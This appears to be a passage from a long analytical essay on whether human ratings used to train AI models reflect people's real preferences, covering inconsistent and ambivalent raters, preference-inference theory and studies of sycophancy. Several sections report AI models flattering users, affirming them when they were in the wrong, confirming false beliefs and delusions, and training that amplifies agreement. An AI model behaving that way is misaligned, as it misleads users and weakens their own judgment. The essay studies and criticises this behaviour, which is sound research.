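As in an election, a rater can also gain by misreporting her preferences. Suppose reflective Ana knows how training works and that she is outnumbered. If she pretends to prefer the mixed answer to the candid one, the mixed answer's Borda count rises to 0.7 and it beats praise, so she gets her second choice instead of her last. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise this problem for groups of raters, but it applies equally to one person who doesn't trust her other moods. Few people would think of doing this when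 clicking a thumb icon, but a developer can't assume that the most reflective ratings are also the most sincere.

Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If we could compare how strongly Ana cares in each state, we could average the two states' values and satisfy his conditions without a dictator. The impossibility, like the table of averages, therefore depends on whether a single scale can cover both states.

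### Values and errors look the same from outside

Perhaps the developer should work out which of Ana's ratings are mistakes and correct them, rather than combine the states. Conitzer and colleagues are wary of such corrections. They ask whether the "true" values behind people's ratings correspond to anything real, and warn that someone with the power to correct ratings could use it to remove inconvenient ones.

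A more basic obstacle comes from research on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into two unknowns, a reward function R that represents what the person values and a planner p that turns those values into behavior, including every bias and weakness. Observers see only the resulting behavior, π = p(R).

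"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" proves that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behavior. The result holds even if we know what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more data doesn't help.

Suppose that Ana always gives praise a thumbs-up and candor a thumbs-down. Here are two explanations:

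| | Value of praise | Value of candor | How she rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants praise | 1 | 0 | Approves what she values more |
| She wants candor | 0 | 1 | Approves what she values less |

Both predict every click correctly, but they imply opposite training. The second is an extreme version of akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, so it is less perverse than it may look. Someone who smokes daily while wishing to quit fits it fairly well.

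When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning the first explanation into the second only requires reversing her values and the way she acts on them, which adds very little to the program. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this works for any person, so every explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could always design a language that makes a favorite theory short.

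They also show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. One is that a person values nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she values whatever she does, so she never makes a mistake. They argue, though they don't prove, that any explanation we would find sensible is more complicated, because it has to specify when people err and by how much. A sensible explanation of Ana's behavior might be that she overrates praise of her own writing, especially after a bad day, but judges a recipe or a train timetable well. The simplest explanation treats every click as correct, so a preference for simplicity would push a developer toward flattering her.

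Asking Ana doesn't avoid the theorem, because her reply is also behavior. A person who wanted praise but liked to appear tough would also say she wanted candor. To learn from the reply, the developer has to assume that what people say about themselves is usually informative. That assumption is reasonable, but it can't come from the ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

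Looking inside a person's head might help more. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to stay in against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has a better hand. She makes the same move either way, but bases it on the cards in the first case and on Bob's manner in the second. Someone who could see her calculation could tell which she wanted, provided they already knew what its parts stood for.

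### Which assumptions are enough?

The theorem rules out learning values from behavior alone, but a learner can also use assumptions about people. People judge each other's weaknesses every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and they hope that a few such assumptions plus plenty of data would be enough to infer values. Preference-based training already makes one such assumption. It treats errors as random, so it takes whatever a person picks more often to be what she prefers.

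*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt to replace that assumption. Its algorithm allows for present bias by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures how impatient the person is. It also allows for false beliefs and random error, and it compares many combinations of preferences and weaknesses to find which best explain what the person did.

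They tested the new algorithm on a simple map with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. A person who doesn't foresee temptation takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in, while one who does foresee it takes a longer route to avoid the shop. In the most relevant test, someone ate donuts on two occasions and took the long way to the cafe on a third. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise. The new algorithm gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, even though two of the three choices were donuts.

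Fifty people saw the same three trips, and 54% thought the diner preferred the cafe. With a margin of error of 7 points, that is compatible with an even split, so it is weak support for the algorithm. It also measures agreement with human guesses, because nobody could check what an imaginary diner wanted. The paper's other experiments suggest that people tend to see temptation when they already know what someone wants. Participants who had first seen evidence that the diner preferred the cafe rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible reason for choosing the donut. Without that evidence, participants more often suggested that the diner liked that branch better or didn't know about the other one.

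The detour was the main evidence in this test, because a person who simply loved donuts would have no reason to walk around the shop. Ana's thumbs-up can show that she approved an answer, but not that she would have gone out of her way to avoid it.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even the right assumptions may not be enough. If a person doesn't discount the future at a constant rate, her behavior generally doesn't reveal enough about her values to identify what would be best for her. In Ana's choice between praise worth 5 today and a better draft tomorrow, suppose we know that she counts anything later at 0.6 of its value. If she takes the praise, we learn that the draft is worth less than 8.33 to her, since 0.6 × 8.33 is 5. We don't learn whether it is worth more than 5, in which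 case she would have done better to wait. We could find that out by having her choose a week ahead.

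## Is an inconsistent rating a sign of inner conflict?

People rate the same thing differently for many reasons, and most of them don't involve inner conflict. Suppose a developer shows Ana an answer that praises her, then shows it again a few weeks later. She gives it 90 out of 100 the first time and 40 the second. One score may come from her love of praise and the other from her wish to be less moved by it, but the developer can't conclude that from the difference alone.

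| Why Ana's ratings differ | What would show it |
|---|---|
| She wasn't paying attention | She also gets easy cases wrong, such as an answer that only repeats the question |
| She has no opinion | Her ratings follow no pattern, and she picks "no preference" if she can |
| She formed a view on the spot | Her ratings change with the wording or the order of the answers |
| She read the question differently | The difference disappears once the question says exactly what to judge |
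| She learned something | Her rating changes once, and she stands by the new one |
| She is ambivalent | She reports strong liking and strong dislike on the same occasion |
| Different sides of her won | Her ratings go back and forth with her mood, and she can describe both sides when calm |

Two ratings are rarely enough to distinguish learning from inner conflict. If Ana has since learned that the middle of her draft is weak, a third rating should be near 40 again. If her two desires alternate, it could easily return to 90, especially if somebody has just criticized her work.

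Even careful experts can read the same text differently on a second occasion. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments, labeled each segment's role in the story, and repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. Both sets of labels followed much the same sequence, but they started one step apart. Inattention is unlikely to produce such an orderly shift, though the evidence comes from only one reader.

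### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They borrow two categories from research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion but replies because somebody asked. A constructed preference is a view formed on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. Their other two categories are measurement artifacts, which come from confusion or carelessness, and genuine preferences, which may still be unsettled.

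They looked for these in two datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, PRISM, for which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". For the second, *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, rather than rating AI answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 136 inconsistent pairs among 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

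They then narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. For example, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers could think of no preference that would explain this, so they called it a non-attitude. Someone else gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater had in mind.

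The researchers acknowledge that these labels are their own interpretations. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes because they thought nobody could have a stable preference about such messages. The pattern therefore partly reflects their assumption. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so their results can't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. They concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same from outside.

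### How much inconsistency is there?

The main counts include many differences in rating that may be reasonable. In 70 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompts were identical but the answers were not. An appendix gives a much larger count at the same similarity threshold, with 43,933 similar pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. PRISM has only 68,371 ratings, so many of these pairs are probably different answers to the same prompt, which people ought to rate differently.

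The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences went in the direction they expected.

The better evidence comes from the three pairs of prompts treated as equivalent. A rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. That difference is hard to defend as a judgment of harm. But one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and another pair is more debatable because it matches a question about finding weaknesses in an app "without exploiting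 them" with one asking for "detailed steps".

Even the 44 identical PRISM items may not show people changing their minds. After the opening message, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model side by side. The two answers would sometimes have been identical, which would produce the kind of pair that Ghafouri and colleagues selected. In one of their examples, a participant thanked the model for its advice and received the same reply about investing money twice, scoring it 100 and 50. The participant is unlikely to have had that exact exchange on two separate occasions. But the three scores for "Hello" can't all come from one two-answer screen, so at least some repeats must have happened separately.

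Participants who scored two identical answers on one screen so differently may have moved the slider up for the one they chose, since they also had to pick one answer to continue with. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that chosen answers in PRISM average 81.7 points and the rest 54.1, although a judge's scores for the two groups differ by only about 5. Some gap is inevitable because people tend to choose what they rate higher, but this one seems too large to reflect quality alone.

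Most people rate identical answers similarly. Kirk and colleagues found 44 other cases in which one person's prompt received identical answers, usually from related models. The median difference in ratings was 1 point and the average was 5.8. Ghafouri and colleagues selected their cases for rating differences of at least 15 points, so those cases are likely to be unusual.

### Who gets dropped?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that dropping the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This sounds as though people who contradict themselves are deciding what counts as harmful. But "inconsistent" has a different meaning here. No one rated anything twice. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator:

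Inconsistency = variance of her scores within a theme / expected variance of her scores in a random set of prompts of the same size

Suppose an annotator gives 10 to a question about avoiding self-injury and 95 to a request for methods of self-injury. This gap within one theme raises her measured inconsistency, even though she may be drawing a sensible distinction that she would draw again tomorrow. An annotator who gives every prompt on the theme 90 counts as highly consistent.

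The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency biases annotators toward permissive verdicts, but it could also mean that annotators who make finer distinctions find more prompts harmless. In simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. To interpret these numbers, we would need to know how many verdicts flip when a developer drops half the annotators at random.

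The researchers consider the objection that careless annotators explain the inconsistencies. They answer that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. Another objection is that a better statistical model of noise could account for the inconsistencies. They reply that someone with no opinion and someone whose opinion depends on the wording need different treatment, which extra parameters wouldn't provide. On cost, they estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about 5% to the budget. They leave open how common the problem is in other datasets and whether filtering improves the reward models trained afterward.

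### Was there a preference before the question?

Another experiment makes a stronger case that raters' preferences can be shallow. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice the swap 91% of the time. One participant had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

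The original choices may still not have been arbitrary. Participants no longer saw the two answers together and had little reason to suspect a trick. Some of their explanations fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so they may have remembered their reasons without noticing the swap. Wu also cites an earlier study of moral attitudes, in which people missed a smaller share of the swaps, about 67%. Ana might notice a swap more quickly if a page listed harsh criticism of her own draft as her choice. But the experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a settled preference.

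People's general wishes seem steadier than their ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. When shown their own descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, though 47% edited them when given the chance. The 92% figure probably overstates stability, because agreeing with an old statement is easier than writing the same one again. The participants also talked with four models, rated each conversation and ranked the models. Within a single session, they ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time.

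A person can have fairly stable wishes about AI and still give unstable ratings. If someone wants candor in general but rates flattery highly on some days, we can't tell from the inconsistency alone whether her ratings are noisy or she is conflicted.

### Steady ratings from a divided rater

A rater can also be consistent despite deep inner conflict. If Ana always gives in to her desire for praise, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, she picks praise every time, and anyone using a test based on repeated ratings would conclude that she has a genuine preference for it.

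Suppose Ana picks praise over candor with probability q, independently each time. The chance that two of her ratings agree is

q² + (1 − q)²

| How often she picks praise | Chance that two ratings agree |
|---|---|
| Always | 100% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% |
| Never | 100% |

Ana's ratings look less reliable the more evenly matched her desires are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that annotators whose repeated ratings agree only about half the time are probably producing non-attitudes. Ana at 60% would be hard to distinguish from someone who doesn't care, even though she may care more than anyone else in the dataset.

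Filtering out inconsistent raters can make training worse. Imagine 100 raters who all wish that praise moved them less. Fifty always choose praise over candor anyway, and the other fifty choose candor half the time. The raters therefore choose praise in 75% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score about 1.1 higher than candor. If the developer drops the inconsistent raters, the rest choose praise every time. No finite gap fits that perfectly, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until something else stops it. The remaining data look cleaner, but only because the developer has removed all the choices in which raters resisted praise.

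Ghafouri and colleagues call consistency "necessary but not sufficient" for a valid rating. They give the example of an annotator who steadily applies an odd reading of the question. A rater who always gives in would also be consistent without giving valid ratings. But for a divided rater, consistency doesn't seem necessary either. If Ana resists half the time, both her desires are real and both affect her ratings. The researchers partly allow for this, accepting that someone who picks an answer 75% of the time may have a weak preference worth learning from.

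They also list other signs of a genuine preference. It should stay the same when the wording changes, predict what the person does, and fit her related attitudes. If Ana always gives in to praise, her preference would probably pass the tests of wording and behavior, because she would keep returning to a flattering assistant. Only comparing it with her other attitudes could reveal the conflict, and that requires asking her what she thinks of flattery.

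### Measuring liking and disliking separately

Psychologists can study ambivalence in people who haven't contradicted themselves. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin note that researchers traditionally treated mixed evaluations as error, much as the Bradley-Terry formula does. Priester and Petty (1996) point out that if Hamlet rated suicide on a single scale from bad to good, he might give a neutral answer, which would hide most of his conflict. *Mixed feelings* (Schneider and Schwarz, 2017) gives the more ordinary example of a pecan pie whose sweetness is appealing but whose calories are off-putting.

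The usual remedy is to ask two questions. In *The path of ambivalence*, participants rate how positive they feel about something when they consider only its good aspects, and how negative they feel when they consider only its bad ones. If P and N are the two ratings, then

Ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first term is higher when the reactions are strong, and the second lowers the result when one reaction outweighs the other. Here are three possible raters of a praising answer, on scales from 0 to 10:

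| Rater | P | N | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who enjoys it and finds it unhelpful | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| An annotator who doesn't care | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben, who is glad of the praise | 9 | 1 | −3 |

On a single scale, Ana and the annotator might both choose the midpoint. *Beyond the bipolar* reports that some people who choose a midpoint say they have mixed feelings. *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* explains that two scales separate these cases, since two low ratings indicate neutrality and two high ones indicate ambivalence.

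The closest applications to AI concern robots. *Let's not be indifferent about robots* argues that neutral ratings of robots can mask ambivalence, and *Robocalypse?* examines how a robot's autonomy contributes to mixed attitudes. People's attitudes toward robots may be quite different from their reactions to a particular chatbot's answer. Both papers also describe ambivalent people as taking longer to evaluate things and putting off choosing, which are possible signs of ambivalence that don't require extra questions. A developer could record how long Ana takes to rate an answer, but a slow rating might only mean that the answer was long or that she read it carefully.

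The two scales can still miss the conflict Frankfurt had in mind. Ana might find a compliment purely pleasant and object only to how much it moves her. If she gives it a 9 for liking and a 0 for disliking, her ambivalence is −4.5, even lower than Ben's. Her conflict is about her own desire, and neither question covers that.

Psychologists also ask people directly how much conflict they feel. People tend to report more conflict when their attitude differs from the one they would like to have, even after researchers account for their mix of positive and negative reactions. Asking Ana directly might therefore reveal her second-order desire where the two scales fail, but only if she is aware of the conflict at the time.

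## Do people approve of AI answers they later regret?

A rater may be unaware of any conflict when she approves an answer and discover it later, when she regrets her approval. Suppose Ana gives the assistant's praise a thumbs-up on Monday and wishes on Friday that the assistant had been blunt. A developer could learn something from her regret that the click didn't show, but developers rarely find out about it. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies seldom observe whether a conversation later changed what a user did or helped with her problem. Most of the evidence therefore compares people's approval with something researchers can see sooner, such as the rest of the conversation or other people's verdicts.

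### Thumbs-ups for Claude

In the largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a single conversation usually doesn't show what the user values or what they did next.

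An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each conversation from "none" to "severe" on each of the three risks. For example, it was to grade the risk to a user's beliefs as moderate if Claude validated something questionable, and as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion. The researchers also had it look for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for her. They then compared the share of thumbs-ups with the average for all rated interactions:

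| What was at risk | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Regret is easier to see in a second sample, 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Some users had sent Claude's drafts to partners, relatives or exes, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me", much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict says of his craving. Signs of such actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%, and most of those users still held the beliefs. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of them.

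The low ratings in the right-hand column are less informative than they look. The signs of distorted actions and value judgments often included expressions of regret, so the researchers were partly selecting users who were already unhappy. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and the study has no earlier and later ratings from the same person, so it can't show how many people came to regret an answer they had approved.

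The high ratings for false beliefs are more troubling. Someone who doesn't know she has been misled sees nothing to regret, so a developer who relied on regret to find bad answers would miss the ones that misled her.

Some of the approval may have innocent explanations. A user may like a message Claude wrote for her because it is good. She may also be happy to let Claude decide, and the researchers accept that their result could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Without ratings of other answers to the same request, we can't tell whether users liked the risky feature or something that came with it. The researchers did find the same pattern in every subject area, so it can't be explained only by people liking conversations about some subjects, such as relationships, more than others, such as broken code.

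The users who rate conversations may be unusual too. Anthropic notes that people tend to give feedback on conversations that were notably good or bad. The grading is also approximate. Over 95% of the AI model's grades were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels. A conversation graded "moderate" that should have been "mild" would be within one level and still be wrongly counted as risky.

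Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a standard reward model, like users, favors such answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering answer, such as a claim to confirm or a plea to be told what to do. They kept the 360 that most often led a model instructed to give disempowering answers to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the reward model selected the highest-scoring answer from samples of increasing size.

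Suppose half of the answers are disempowering and the reward model picks from four. A reward model that always scored disempowering answers below the others would pick one only when all four were disempowering, about 6% of the time. One that always scored them above the others would pick one about 94% of the time. The real reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked disempowering answers about as often as they occurred, however many answers it could choose from.

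So this reward model hadn't learned much of the preference seen in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either. The AI grader sometimes classified answers inconsistently for no apparent reason. Random errors like these make trends look weaker, so the reward model may have a modest preference that the test missed. The prompts were also synthetic and deliberately extreme.

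### Being told you are right

Unlike the Claude data, experiments can compare similar people who were given different answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. It also reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

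In the first of the two earlier experiments, 804 people imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose four posts where the forum had judged the author to be in the wrong and GPT-4o had disagreed. Each participant read an AI answer that sided with either the forum or the author. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the participant's behavior as either justified or unjustified.

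Participants then answered questions on numerical scales, mostly from 1 to 7. Here is how much higher or lower the average was among those who got the sycophantic answers:

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the model again | +13% | +13% |

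People gave better ratings to answers that made them less willing to apologize. This held across different scenarios and kinds of participant. It is a concern for developers who train on ratings, because the training could reinforce such answers.

The comparison was with criticism, though, not balanced advice. In the second experiment, the less flattering model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite, or how people would have rated something like Ana's mixed answer. The 9% difference in rated quality is smaller than one might expect, given that one group heard they were right and the other heard they were wrong. People seem fairly willing to give decent ratings to an AI model that criticizes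 them.

It is also unclear who deserved the criticism in the second experiment. The forum had judged the imagined conflicts, but nobody judged the real ones, which the researchers had chosen to be ambiguous. Some participants may have been right not to apologize.

Participants who talked to the sycophantic model often called it "objective" or "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked to the critical one. This suggests one way people could approve of flattery without any inner conflict. If Ana wants candor and mistakes praise for it, her thumbs-up agrees with her second-order desire as far as she knows. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might change their preferences if they could see that an answer was sycophantic, but they collected the ratings before telling participants about the secret instructions and didn't ask for new ratings afterward.

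### A weekend with GPT-4o

The withdrawn GPT-4o update, which was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, is the best-known case of approval being a poor guide to a released product. OpenAI judged its pre-launch trial by users' thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the model. The trial and the automated tests both had good results, but none of the tests used in the launch decision tracked sycophancy. The only sign of a problem was the doubts of expert testers, some of which were about tone and style.

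OpenAI followed the users' ratings and launched the new version, finishing the rollout on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the old version on Monday. The company later called the launch "the wrong call" and said it would let testers' judgments block future launches even when users' ratings are good.

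OpenAI hasn't reported that the people who liked the update in the trial later changed their minds. It says it relied on early usage, internal signals and feedback from a much larger group of users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI said no single default personality could suit them all. Perhaps some people loved the update throughout while others hated it from the first message. That would be disagreement between people, which needs a different remedy from conflict within a person.

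OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it worries that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. A thumbs-down may therefore deserve more trust than a thumbs-up, since people rarely give a thumbs-down because an answer flattered them.

### Does training on ratings cause sycophancy?

Many researchers have assumed that models flatter people because raters like flattery. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this would happen. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose Ana tells the assistant that the middle of her draft works well, and she is wrong. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with her. Training on the reward model's scores then changes that share by

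p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(score/β) among answers that agree with Ana, and m₀ is the same average among answers that correct her. A smaller β gives the scores more influence. Every factor except m₁ − m₀ is positive, so agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

If 30% of the starting model's answers agree with Ana, agreeing answers score 1, correcting answers score 0, and β is 1, then training raises the share that agree to 54%. If only 1% agree at first, the same scores raise the share to 2.7%. This kind of training multiplies a habit the model already has, so a model that almost always corrects people is fairly unlikely to start agreeing with them often.

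Weak training shifts a model toward whichever kind of answer has the higher average score. Strong training, where β is small, can shift it the other way, because exp(score/β) then gives far more weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is particularly charming, scores 5. Correcting answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.5. If the model agrees 30% of the time before training, it agrees 29% of the time after training with β at 10, but 71% with β at 1. A developer who sees sycophancy fall after a little training might therefore be surprised to see it rise after much more.

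The scores come from raters' choices. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits those choices exactly, agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones when the average log-odds of raters choosing them are positive. Agreement can win most comparisons and still score lower on average, because a few pairs in which raters strongly reject it can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. For example, if raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.1.

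Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. An agreeing answer may feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's mistake. The second reason applies most strongly when the rater also wrote the prompt, so they conjecture, but haven't tested, that letting people rate answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models. If they are right, that would be a reason not to let Ana rate answers about her own draft.

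They tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made sycophancy more common. On the others, corrections scored higher on average, and a larger set made sycophancy less common. The theory therefore predicts well whether sycophancy will rise or fall on a given prompt, but it doesn't imply that training on ratings must make a model more sycophantic overall.

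Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that this stage is the main culprit. They studied three small models whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed a user's opinions, or protected a user's self-image when giving advice. These are the percentages of sycophantic answers:

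| Test | Model | Base model | After training on example answers | After preference-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Echoes opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
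| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference-based training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It lowered it in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. The largest late increase came from a stage without preference data, when training OLMo 3 on tasks that a computer can check made it echo opinions 11.7 points more often.

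Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanies sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data produced it. The example answers produced it about as strongly as the preference data did, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. But within the preference data, the chosen answers produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones for all three models. Shapira and colleagues' theory requires this lean toward agreement, though it had little effect here.

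Ratings may also have had an influence that Yang and colleagues couldn't measure. Many of the example answers came from leading AI models that had already gone through preference-based training. If raters' liking for flattery made those models more flattering, the examples they wrote for a small model could have been flattering too. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that larger models may behave differently.

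The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. If reward models favor agreement on some prompts and correction on others, we should expect mixed results like those in the table. They still disagree about where to intervene. Shapira and colleagues would correct the scores, while Yang and colleagues would start with the earlier training data, because most of the sycophancy is already there before the model is trained on ratings.

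For divided raters, the more important finding may be how little flattery preference-based training removed. After this training, which relies on people's ratings of a model's answers, the three models still echoed users' opinions 82–92% of the time. The reward model in the Claude study similarly neither encouraged nor discouraged flattery much. If most people wanted less flattery on reflection and rated answers accordingly, we would expect the training to reduce it more consistently. Either fewer people want less flattery than its critics suppose, or their ratings don't reflect that wish.

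### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have collected far more clicks than AI developers have, and researchers have compared those clicks with what users say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2023) showed people tweets from two versions of their Twitter feed and asked whether they wanted to see each tweet. Twitter's algorithm had ranked one version by expected engagement, and the other was in chronological order.

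Overall, people didn't want 13% of the tweets in each feed, and they wanted slightly more of the tweets in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological one, 65% against 63%. But among political tweets, they didn't want 22% of those in the engagement-based feed, compared with 16% in the chronological one. So engagement was a decent guide to what people said they wanted, except on politics, which can hold people's attention by annoying them. If ratings of AI answers work similarly, they may be reliable for recipes but not for Ana's draft, and an average over all subjects could hide the problem.

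*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the gap between what people choose and what they want depends on how automatically they act. In a laboratory experiment, algorithms trained on more automatic behavior were more biased. The researchers then examined two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. One ranks friends' posts in the News Feed, which people scroll through without much thought. The other suggests new friends, whom people choose more deliberately. The News Feed algorithm was less likely to show white users posts from their Black friends and Muslim users posts from their Hindu friends. The researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

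The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the Facebook comparison alone can't prove that automatic behavior was responsible, but the experiment supports that explanation. The same theory would place ratings of AI answers somewhere between automatic and deliberate behavior. A paid annotator comparing two answers against written guidelines is acting deliberately, but a user who quickly taps a thumbs-up or thumbs-down before her next message may not be. The theory doesn't establish that deliberate choices better reflect what people truly want. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, the researchers accept that nobody can know this for certain, and they use "preferences" as shorthand for considered decisions.

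### Regret or new information?

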